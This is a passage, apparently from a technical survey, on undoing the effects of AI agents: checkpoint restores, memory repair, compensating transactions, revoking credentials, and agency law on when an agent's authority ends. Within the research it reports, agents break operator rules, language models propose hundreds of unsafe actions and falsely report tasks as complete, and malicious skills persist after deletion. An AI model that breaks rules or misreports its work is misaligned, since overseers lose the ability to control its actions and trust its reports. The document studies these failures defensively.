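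In one experiment, an agent generated a reference number and transferred money through a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. The next step failed, and the agent went back to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then generated a new reference number, and the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials with one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, can't establish a general rate. But a more capable model would have the same problem, because it couldn't reproduce a random number that wasn't in the checkpoint.

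Restoring an agent can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent uses it. If somebody then restores the agent to a point between receiving the approval and using it, the agent holds the approval again and has no record of having used it. Somebody could direct it to delete another customer's data with the same approval. Zheng and colleagues propose a rule that used credentials must stay used after a restore. In their tests, a service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused every reuse.

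That list has to be stored outside the recovery boundary, like the identifier a domain controller uses to detect that it has been rolled back. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after a database restore. The restore had also rolled back the records that should have shown the token was spent.

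ACRFence itself is a design for a program that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log:

- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the original reply without acting again.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the payment has a new recipient, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
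- If the request reuses a spent credential, it warns the agent before the call goes out.

The comparison needs judgement, because a new reference number usually doesn't matter but a new recipient does. The comparison could go wrong if the planner owed the same hotel two deposits of $200. Zheng and colleagues have tested the failures but haven't built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would make such mistakes.

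Approvals can also go wrong in the framework's own resume function. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. Most of the tests didn't use a language model. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a checkpoint doesn't repeat completed work, but in the tests CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LlamaIndex tells developers to make earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph reused finished results after a pause for approval, but ran recorded work again after the operating system killed the process. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the logic.

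Khan also had several processes resume from the same approval at once, as might happen if a firm ran copies of its agent on two servers. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action once. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in each of 10 trials. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. Only one claim can succeed, and the action happened exactly once in each of 10 trials.

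Going back to an approval and answering differently was also unreliable, because LangGraph saved the second answer but never used it. If the planner's owner approved the theatre payment, noticed the wrong guest count and went back to say no, LangGraph would record the refusal, but the outcome would not change.

### Work that others have built on

Sometimes an operator wants to restore one part of a job and keep the rest. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that works in two stages. It first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks one of the times and sends out invitations. Afterward, the calendar data turns out to have been out of date. The software can restore the first stage and run it again, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations. That would leave the three people invited to a meeting that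 the assistant's records no longer support.

DART is a system that decides whether such a partial restore makes sense. It accepts a checkpoint only if five conditions hold:

1. The system can identify exactly which subtask failed.
2. The checkpoint belongs to that subtask and marks a point from which it can cleanly restart.
3. The restore will repeat only that subtask.
4. No later step that has already committed used the output that the restore would discard.
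5. The restore doesn't reach back past an effect that the developer has marked as off limits for rollback.

If several checkpoints qualify, DART uses the latest. If none qualifies, it reruns the whole task instead of doing a partial restore. In the calendar example, going back to the start of the first stage fails the fourth condition because the second stage used the first stage's list of times to send the invitations.

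Yang and colleagues tested DART by injecting errors into tasks such as navigation, filling in schedules and diagnosing faults. In 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 partial restores and blocked 12. Their audit found all 35 restores safe and all 12 refusals justified. When the researchers removed the check on later steps, the system allowed restores that invalidated finished work in all three areas. In one scheduling case, restoring from LangGraph's checkpoint failed, and starting over meant repeating about 25 steps. DART found a later checkpoint that preserved the committed work and repeated only one step.

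Rerunning the whole task is a less safe fallback than Yang and colleagues suggest. They describe it as always safe but wasteful, but in the calendar example it would send a second set of invitations while the first was still in people's inboxes. Somebody would have to cancel the first set beforehand or tell the recipients which invitations to ignore.

DART also relies on developers to specify in advance where each subtask begins and ends, what it produces and which effects allow a rollback. It responds only to visible errors, such as a failed tool call. The planner's wrong guest count has not caused one, because the theatre agreed to hold 80 seats. If the owner reported the error manually, the fourth condition would still rule out restoring the step that produced the figure, because the theatre hold depends on it.

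### A false memory and everything derived from it

To fix the guest count, the firm would rather delete one false entry than roll back three weeks of memory. But deleting the entry doesn't remove what the planner has since derived from it. By Wednesday, that may include a plan for an 80-person supper, a note to hire two coaches, and a saved routine for booking this client's outings.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats everything derived from a malicious skill as needing repair. In one experiment, agents learned from a library containing eight malicious skills and wrote new skills based on them. The experimenters then deleted the original eight. In the fifth round, agents using Qwen3 still reproduced the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks, while with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the rate returned to normal immediately. Because deleting the source may have almost no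 effect with some models, the operator has to check the skills that remain.

Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed have any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it took. Three papers from 2026 offer some measurements.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after deleting or correcting a stored item or changing a tool that it depended on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent. More than nine in ten of the agent's later actions still used invalid information.

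Their own method, MemoRepair, first withdraws everything derived from the faulty item, so the agent can't use any of it during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from sound information and puts an item back only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired too. Since rebuilding costs time and money, MemoRepair chooses which items to attempt. Let *w*ᵢ be the value of repairing item *i*, *c*ᵢ its cost, and *x*ᵢ either 1 for an item it selects or 0 for one it leaves out. It maximises

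Σ (*w*ᵢ − *λc*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ, with *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ whenever item *i* needs item *j*.

The number *λ* sets how much weight MemoRepair gives to cost, and the condition prevents it from rebuilding the coach booking routine before the guest plan that the routine relies on. At the researchers' chosen setting, MemoRepair restored over 91% of what attempting every repair would have restored, at between 57% and 76% of the cost.

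No affected item remained in use afterwards. The design guarantees this if the system has a complete record of which items were derived from which, but most memory systems lack such a record. Without one, the planning firm might have to search the planner's files for the number 80, and it would miss "hire two coaches", which doesn't contain it. After a correction, MemoRepair rebuilt only 45% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 33% on the other, so the agent had to work without the rest.

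Withdrawing everything may also be excessive, because many conclusions survive a correction. The planner's note that the party is too big for a minibus, for example, is true of 60 people as well as 80. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, using a simulated supply-chain assistant. It received 24 facts, six of them false, and drew conclusions from them before the researchers corrected the false ones. In one set of runs, only 682 of 2,630 checks on derived conclusions, about a quarter, found one that needed repair. But when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the related questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

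Chae and colleagues explain how a system can find the conclusions that need repair without recording every link. They define a certificate as a set of source facts that guarantees a conclusion whatever the other facts are. Suppose the planner chose an indoor venue because the client dislikes the cold, and had also read a forecast of rain. The client's dislike is a certificate for the choice, so a corrected forecast doesn't affect it. If the client's preference changes, the planner must reconsider the choice using all the facts, including the forecast.

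In the longest chains of reasoning tested, a language model that recorded only the facts supporting each conclusion kept about half of the links. Those links were enough to find 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong, while a random selection of the same number found only about two-thirds. How many links can be left out depends on how much redundancy the reasoning has. In a second test, each answer was a chain of lookups in which every link was essential, so almost none could be left out. Much of the planner's work resembles the second test, because the seats, meals and coach places all follow directly from the number of guests.

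Repairing an agent's memory doesn't automatically correct what the agent does with it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. In each case, a false memory had already led the agent to a wrong answer, and the researchers identified that memory for the repair method.

| Repair method | Correct answer after repair | Recovered cases that failed again |
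|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| Ask a language model to judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% |
| Trace dependencies and redo only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% |
| Trace dependencies but redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% |

Erasing everything does badly because it also destroys true memories the agent needs. The last column gives the share of repaired agents that went wrong again when they received the same request with the repaired memory. Redoing nearly every step reduced this share to 7.1%, but took about four times as many model calls as the more selective method. The extra calls would be worth the money for a guest count that affects several payments.

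The tracing method keeps a plan if at least one sound source supports it, even if that source supports only part of the plan. This weakness matters for the planner because a supper plan based on the false guest count and a correct list of allergies could be kept with 80 places in it. The experiment also provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because the method classified 141 of the 143 candidates as still adequately supported and left them in use.

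### Going back to older software

An operator may also return to an earlier version of the agent's software, perhaps after a bad update. This can bring old faults back. Khan notes that two faults in LangGraph's resume function appeared in its 1.1 releases and were gone by version 1.2.9, so a firm that reverted to an affected release would have them again. The old software also has to handle data and requests that arrived after it was replaced.

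Knight Capital's staff had this problem in 2012 when they removed new code from seven servers during the trading failure. According to the SEC's order, Knight had meant to install that code on eight servers but had missed one. The new code reused a flag, a marker on incoming orders, that had once activated a trading function Knight had stopped using years earlier. On the eighth server, the flag still activated the old function, which kept sending trades because it no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order.

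The staff restored the earlier software on the other seven servers by removing the new code, but orders with the flag kept arriving. These orders now triggered the old function on all eight servers, and the losses grew. Before the planning firm reverts its planner, it should find out what the old version would do with the ledger entries and scheduled jobs created since the update. It can test this on a copy that has no credentials and no way to contact anyone.

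## Undoing effects in the outside world

Restoring the planner's records doesn't cancel its bookings or return its payments. Compensating for those often costs money and can fail in the same ways as the original requests. Some effects can't be compensated for. It's usually better to delay an effect until the rest of the plan is settled, but many effects can't wait that long.

### Sagas

A long-running database transaction holds resources that shorter transactions need. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Other work can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that have already run.

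Call the steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₙ* and their compensations *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *Cₙ*. If everything works, the database runs *T*₁ to *Tₙ* and needs no compensations. If step *k* + 1 fails, it runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₖ*, *Cₖ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Suppose the theatre gives ticket holders a discount at its restaurant, and the planner has booked seats and then supper. If the planner cancelled the seats first, the restaurant might charge full price for supper before the planner could cancel it.

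A saga gives up the isolation of an ordinary transaction, which hides its changes until all of them commit. Each step of a saga commits by itself, so other people can see and act on it straight away. The theatre may turn away another customer because the planner has taken the last 60 seats. If the coach booking then fails, the planner can return the seats, but the other customer may have gone elsewhere. Compensation therefore leads to an acceptable state rather than the original one.

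### Effects that can wait and effects that can be reversed

How to handle an effect depends on whether it can wait until the rest of the plan is settled and what can offset it afterwards. The planner's work includes effects with several combinations of these properties.

| Effect | Can it wait? | What offsets it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirming the evening to guests | yes | nothing, though a correction can follow |
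| Change to the firm's own booking file | yes | restoring the old text |
| Free 48-hour hold on theatre seats | no, the planner needs the theatre's answer | releasing the seats |
| Hotel booking with a cancellation fee | no, the planner needs the hotel's answer | cancelling, for a fee |
| Non-refundable ticket on sale today only | no | nothing |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing agents' tool calls, uses a similar classification. It carries out reversible actions immediately, including those that cost something to reverse, because the agent needs their results. It holds back emails, money transfers and physical actions until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. Jim Gray proposed deferring such "real actions" in 1981. The non-refundable ticket is the hardest case because neither method helps, so a person should approve the purchase first.

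An effect can also move from one row to another over time. A hotel may allow free cancellation until a week before the stay, charge one night's rent after that, and give no refund on the day. If the planner's ledger lists the booking only as "refundable", the owner may plan a cancellation that is no longer free. The ledger should also record when the terms change.

### Choosing the order of a booking

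Suppose the planner has to book a hotel, a coach and theatre seats, and then email the guests. In this invented example, cancelling costs $40 for the hotel, $90 for the coach and $300 for the theatre. If the third booking fails, the firm has to cancel the other two.

| Third booking, which fails | Bookings to cancel | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| theatre | hotel and coach | $130 |
| coach | hotel and theatre | $340 |
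| hotel | coach and theatre | $390 |

If the only concern is a failure at the third step, the planner should book the theatre third, because it is the most expensive booking to cancel. It should send the email after all three bookings. If the email went out right after the hotel booking and guests bought train tickets, a failure at the next step would cost the firm $540, including $500 to refund the tickets. Waiting to send the email has almost no downside, since no booking depends on it. If the email fails, the planner can try again without cancelling anything.

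The best order changes if some bookings are more likely to fail than others. Let *cᵢ* be the fee for cancelling booking *i* and *pᵢ* the chance that the attempt to book it fails, and assume that failures are independent. Compare two neighbouring steps, *i* and *j*. If *i* goes first, the firm has to pay *cᵢ* when *i* succeeds and *j* fails, which adds (1 − *pᵢ*)*pⱼcᵢ* to the expected loss. The opposite order adds (1 − *pⱼ*)*pᵢcⱼ*. Everything else stays the same, so *i* should go first when

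*cᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*pᵢ* < *cⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)/*pⱼ*.

Suppose the theatre has a 30% chance of being full, while the hotel and the coach each have a 5% chance of failing. The formula gives 700 for the theatre, 760 for the hotel and 1,710 for the coach, so the theatre should now be booked first. The expected loss is then about $22, compared with $37 if the theatre is booked last. Booking the theatre first is better, even though it has the highest cancellation fee, because it is the most likely to fail and an early failure leaves fewer bookings to cancel.

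The planner does better still if it takes the theatre's free hold, books the hotel and the coach, and then pays for the seats. If the payment always succeeds while the hold lasts, the expected loss falls to $1.33, because the firm loses money only when it has booked the hotel and can't get a coach. Programmers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel. Each provider makes a tentative reservation, which the customer later confirms or cancels. It works only with providers that offer such reservations, and only if the planner finishes before they expire.

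### Holding effects back

Atomix handles the waiting for the agent. A developer groups actions that belong together into a transaction and writes a short adapter for each tool, which classifies its effects. If an adapter holds back an email, the agent receives a notice that the email is in the queue. The transaction then goes through these stages:

1. The agent calls its tools. Atomix records what the transaction has read and which effects it has caused or may cause.
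2. Once all the calls have finished, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction, so nobody can add anything to it.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work can still change anything the transaction depends on.
4. It commits, which releases the emails and makes the bookings final. If something has gone wrong, it discards the emails and cancels the bookings instead, in reverse order of dependency.

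The third stage matters when several agents share a resource. Atomix gives work a sequence number and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource. The frontier of a resource *r* reaches a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has finished. A transaction *T* has the number *e*(*T*) and touches a set of resources *R*(*T*). It may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

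Suppose another of the firm's agents is reducing the number of hotel rooms in transaction 11 while the planner is preparing to email guests their room numbers in transaction 12. Transaction 12 has to wait. If transaction 11 changes the rooms, Atomix aborts transaction 12 because the planner based it on an outdated list.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own versions of older methods. In one test, an agent using GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault on each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished work. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work achieved 53%, effectively a tie. Six other methods, including a saga, achieved 0% to 7%.

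The methods differed more clearly in the next test, which used emails. In each trial, a workflow tried to send an email and then had to be abandoned, for example because a tool failed or its information was out of date. The emails went to a real receiving system, and each method had 500 chances to send one wrongly.

| Method | Messages sent wrongly, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
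| Saga | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email put in the wrong class | 300 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent. The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later, which doesn't work for email. The two older methods that matched Atomix needed 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Another test combined faults with four agents competing over two orders. At the higher fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were clean, compared with 24% for the saga and 62% or 63% for three other methods. Atomix is therefore much safer than a plain saga, but its advantages over the best alternatives are convenience and speed. It also depends heavily on the developer who writes the adapters, as the misclassified email shows.

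Atomix can't guarantee that, of two irreversible effects, either both happen or neither does. If it releases a message to the guests and then fails to release a bank transfer, it can only retry the transfer and, if that fails, report which effect went out. To prevent this, the mail server and the bank would have to share a commit procedure.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the task as a whole. Many safety tools examine one tool call at a time, so they can miss a problem that arises from several individually harmless steps. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading the log and sending the message are both normal, but together they could reveal the key.

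Cordon makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. At the end of the task, it checks this whole record against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules. If the task passes, Cordon applies the local changes and releases the outgoing actions; otherwise, it discards both. After a crash, it doesn't resend an action that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

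Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows in which an ordinary agent always broke a rule. Simplified versions of existing defences blocked 14 violations, noticed 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon blocked all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other problems. On two standard benchmarks, Cordon did not reduce the agent's success rate, which went from 87.5% to 90% on one and stayed at 100% on the other. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

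Either system would make it easier to stop the planner partway through a transaction, because the owner could delete the unsent emails. Neither would detect that 80 is the wrong guest count unless someone had written a rule comparing the number of seats with the client's original request. Neither can hold everything until the end of a job that lasts weeks, because the theatre releases its seats after 48 hours, whether or not the coach quotes have arrived. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of an agent's work, not the whole job. When a later phase fails, the bookings from earlier phases are already final, and the firm has to compensate for them.

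### Compensating after a failure

In a traditional saga, a programmer writes the compensation for every step in advance, which is difficult when an agent decides on its steps as it goes. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a language model write the compensations instead. After a person approves a plan, the model generates one agent to carry out each step and another to compensate for it. The system checks the generated workflow, including its compensations, and revises it until it passes. During execution, a separate validation agent checks each result before it commits. If it finds a fault, a coordinator works out which steps are affected and runs their compensations in reverse order. Compensating for a hotel booking means cancelling it under the hotel's policy, returning the money to the budget and telling the planning agent.

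In March 2025, Chang and Geng evaluated SagaLLM on four scheduling problems, with case studies of four language models. In one problem, friends travelling to a wedding have to collect clothes and a gift, and an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids this mistake by keeping a permanent log of completed actions and planning only what comes next. The case studies support keeping such a log, but the study gives no overall success rates and didn't test whether a compensation written by a model would get money back from a real provider.

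*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles most of the recovery outside the model. A program outside the agent records every tool call in a permanent log, with its inputs and results. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it reads the log backwards and calls the compensating tool for each completed action. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the reply to the booking. RAC then tells the agent what it has done so the agent can continue.

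RAC needs information about which tool reverses which. The agent's developer can list the pairs, or the tool's developer can include them in the tool's description. If neither has done so, RAC queries a language model, as it did in most of the tests. This makes rollback more dependent on the model than one would expect from the permanent log.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary LangGraph agent and with SagaLLM, using the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its results may not reflect the original system. On a set of telecom support tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but the benchmark also counted properly handing a task to a person as a success. SagaLLM handed off almost every task and completed only 2% itself, while RAC completed 99%.

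The researchers also wrote three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each system three times on each.

| Problem | LangGraph | LangGraph told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines that break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Flights for three people, where the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

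SagaLLM often responded to a surprise by making a new plan and cancelling work that was still useful. In an extra run without limits on time or cost, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real hotels, each one might have incurred a fee.

The group booking most resembles the planner's work and has the least reassuring results. When the researchers repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three times. Three runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they show that a better model doesn't automatically make recovery safer.

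If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a search engine but wrong for a tool that sends email. RAC would cancel the flights and report a successful rollback, while the guests still had a message telling them when to be at the airport. It would be safer to treat any tool without a known compensation as irreversible until a developer has confirmed that it changes nothing.

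### When nobody knows whether a call worked

A system can compensate for an effect only if it can confirm that the effect happened. On Tuesday the planner sent the hotel $200 and got no reply. If it cancels a deposit the hotel never received, the hotel may refuse or be confused. If it sends the deposit again, it may pay twice.

An idempotency key, such as "hotel deposit, this outing", makes it safe to retry a payment if the payment provider supports such keys. The provider has to save the key and accept the payment in a single step. Otherwise it could crash after accepting the payment but before saving the key, and the next attempt would pay the deposit again.

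Keys also expire. Suppose the provider remembers them for 24 hours and the planner sent the deposit at 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The owner can safely repeat the request at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, but repeating it at 4 p.m. might cause a second payment. An operator who pauses an agent should therefore find out when its keys and bookings expire. The reply to a repeated request may also be out of date. If the hotel received the deposit and then refunded it, the provider may still reply that the payment succeeded.

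Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, examine what to do when a key has expired or never existed. Their method keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence and removes those that new evidence rules out. If *Bₜ* is the list at time *t*, and the agent takes an action *a* and observes *o*, the new list is

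*Bₜ*₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *Bₜ* and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }.

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the situation that results from taking the action in situation *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the agent would then observe. For the hotel deposit, assuming that the provider's records are always up to date, the list could shrink like this:

| Action | Observation | What may have happened to the request |
|---|---|---|
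| Send the deposit | no reply | it was lost, it is still waiting, or the payment went through |
| Ask the provider | "no payment" | it was lost, or it is still waiting |
| Wait until the provider guarantees that an old request can no longer take effect, then ask again | "no payment" | it was lost |

The planner can safely resend the deposit only after the second "no payment". The method allows an action only if it would do no new harm in any situation still on the list, however unlikely. If the provider gives no guarantee about old requests, the list never gets short enough to allow resending, and the method passes the case to a person.

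Zhu and colleagues first tested 37 simulated cases without a language model. A planning program safely completed 28, as did each of three simpler sets of rules, including one that just checks, waits and then acts. A rule that stopped at the first sign of uncertainty completed 2. The planning program's simulated fees were about 2% lower than those of one of the simpler methods, but it took 9.5 seconds to choose its actions instead of 0.14. For most firms, a fixed set of rules would probably be enough.

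Leaving the decision to a language model worked much worse. Two small models attempted 29 cases each, once with only the evidence and once also with the planning program's advice. They completed 9 of 58 with the evidence alone and 30 of 58 with the advice. Without the advice, they proposed 317 unsafe actions and wrongly declared the task complete 218 times. A separate safety check blocked the unsafe actions in both conditions. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, but an operator can avoid relying on a model by putting the rules in ordinary software.

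The simulations gave every method a complete list of what each provider might do, including how long its delays could last. Real hotels and theatres rarely supply this information, so the study is better evidence for the method of reasoning than for any particular success rate.

### Authority to compensate

Compensation is itself an action in the outside world. A refund request can time out, which leaves the firm unsure whether it has the money back, so the request needs its own idempotency key. A provider can also refuse. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback and sends the user an error when a compensation fails. Because RAC undoes actions in reverse order, the earliest bookings then stay in place until somebody deals with them. Even a successful cancellation may break a contract with the provider.

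Another agent may have built on the booking in the meantime. Suppose the planner reserved 80 seats, and a second agent at the firm promised the 20 spare ones to another client. A compensation that cancels the whole reservation would leave that client without seats. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the agent may not reverse a step while a later step that depends on it still exists or may still take effect. The firm would first have to settle the other client's booking, or cancel only the outing's 60 seats.

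The planner can also lose its authority before compensation starts. An owner who discovers a serious fault will want to revoke all of the planner's credentials at once, but the planner may need them to cancel the coach or ask the hotel for a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. Actions that can't be compensated would need explicit approval in advance. This settles what the firm's rules allow, but the hotel's website will still reject a revoked login.

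A request that has passed its permission check can also take effect after the agent's authority has ended, as happened in one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated cases. If the deposit went through that way, the firm would need a refund, but the planner could no longer ask for one.

Leaving the planner's credentials active until it has finished cancelling would solve this, but it would also let a faulty agent keep making bookings. The firm should instead authorise the compensation separately, before it revokes anything:

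1. Stop the planner from starting new work, and copy its log of bookings, confirmation numbers and cancellation terms to a place that a rollback won't change.
2. Give an employee or a separate recovery program permission to cancel the listed bookings and request refunds, with a spending limit for fees and an end date.
3. Check that this permission works with each provider. Some hotels accept a cancellation only from the account that made the booking, so the employee may need access to that account.
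4. Revoke the planner's credentials.
5. Carry out the compensations, beginning with any whose fees are about to rise, unless another booking depends on them.
6. Withdraw the recovery permission when every item on the list is settled.

If the planner is doing more harm every minute, its owner can't wait for the first three steps. The firm should therefore set up the recovery permission when it first gives the planner access to a provider. If a small hotel has no suitable login, the name of an employee the hotel will recognise on the phone may be enough.

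## Ending an agent's authority in law

Revoking the planner's credentials stops providers from accepting its requests. If an order gets through anyway, whether the planning firm has to honour it depends on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Judges developed this law for human representatives such as brokers and solicitors, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to software. Under its rules, a firm can withdraw an agent's permission and still have to pay for what the agent orders afterwards.

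### Actual and apparent authority

The standard American summary of these rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), usually called the Restatement. Judges and legislators treat it as authoritative, although it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which a principal shows that it wants an agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees.

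An agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way, based on what the principal has said or done. The principal doesn't have to spell out every detail. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier, although the postal service would cost $75. With so little time and no further instructions, the assistant probably has authority for that choice.

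Someone has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that they have authority to act for the principal, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Suppose the planning firm tells the theatre that an employee, Dana, handles its bookings, then privately tells Dana to spend no more than $500. If Dana books seats for $2,000, the theatre can hold the firm to the booking, because the firm created the belief and never mentioned the limit. If a stranger phones the theatre, claims to work for the firm and books seats, the theatre can't hold the firm to the booking, because the belief came only from the stranger.

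Without this protection, a firm could keep the contracts that turned out well and disown the others. Desai and Riedl point out that outsiders could then never rely on agents, so principals would also lose much of the benefit of having them.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, distinguishes an agent's authority from its power. Authority is a matter between the agent and the principal, while power is the ability to create legal relations between the principal and an outsider. Power can outlast authority. In his example, a collector writes to an auction house that a friend will bid up to £75 for a table on his behalf. The collector later tells the friend not to bid, but the friend bids anyway and wins the table for £40. The friend no longer had authority, but the collector has to pay because nobody told the auctioneer.

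### How actual authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.10 of the Restatement list the events that end actual authority. Many of them take effect only when somebody has notice.

| Event | When actual authority ends |
|---|---|
| The principal revokes it | when the agent has notice |
| The agent renounces it | when the principal has notice |
| An individual principal dies | when the agent has notice |
| An individual principal loses mental capacity | when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found incapacity |
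| An individual agent dies | at death |
| A company, as principal or agent, ceases to exist, starts a process that will end it, or has its powers suspended | at that point, unless other law provides differently |
| The two sides have agreed on an end | as agreed |
| Circumstances change | when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree |

A statute can add other events that end an agent's authority. When a principal dies or loses capacity, the agent's authority to deal with an outsider ends once either the agent or that outsider has notice. If a theatre learns of a client's death before the client's agent does, the agent's authority to deal with that theatre has already ended.

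The notice rules protect agents who continue to act in good faith. A human assistant who buys flowers on Tuesday morning, before a dismissal letter sent on Monday arrives, still has actual authority to buy them. People can also plan for their own incapacity by signing a document that lets an agent's authority continue after they lose capacity or begin when they do.

The rule on changed circumstances can end authority without anyone revoking it. Suppose the client cancels the outing and a human planner hears before the firm's owner has said anything. The planner should realise that the firm no longer wants a coach, so the authority to hire one ends. The rule relies on the agent's judgement, which a scheduled job such as the Monday flower order doesn't have.

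### Revocation in breach of a contract

If the firm hires a freelance booker for a year and promises in writing not to revoke their authority, a revocation after three months still takes effect. The freelancer may be able to sue for breach of contract but can't go on making bookings in the firm's name. The freelancer can also give up the role early, though the firm may then be able to sue.

A principal can revoke an agent's ordinary authority even after promising not to, because agency by definition rests on the principal's consent and control. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's commentary, which treats the ability to revoke as part of the right of control. If a promise could make ordinary authority irrevocable, a freelancer acting for a firm could commit it to new contracts against its will. The firm can pay the freelancer for lost work without leaving them that power.

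The agency relationship is also separate from any contract between principal and agent. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, explains that agency requires consent but isn't itself a contract, so somebody can be an agent without payment. Similarly, according to WLR Daily's report of *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Childrens University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014), a client's loss of mental capacity ended a solicitor's actual authority but didn't automatically end the contract between them.

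A power given as security exists to protect its holder or somebody else, so revoking it has no effect unless the two sides agreed that it would. Suppose a firm borrows $20,000 and gives the lender the power to sell its van if it doesn't repay. If the firm could revoke this power after missing a payment, the lender would lose it just when it was needed. The power ends when the firm repays the loan, when selling the van becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. It can survive the death of the person who granted it if the debt does too. A shareholder's proxy, which lets someone else cast the shareholder's votes, can also be irrevocable if it meets the statutory conditions.

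A power counts as security only if it protects a property right or a duty that exists apart from the agency, such as a debt. The grantor must also give the power when that right or duty arises, or in exchange for something. Calling an ordinary agent's authority "irrevocable" doesn't make it security.

This exception could matter to a firm that revokes many credentials in an emergency. For example, a lender might use a program to collect repayments from the firm's account. Blocking the program would stop the collection but not end the lender's right to collect, and it might put the firm in breach of the loan. The firm should find out which credentials belong to its own agents and which belong to someone with a claim against it.

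### When an outsider hasn't heard

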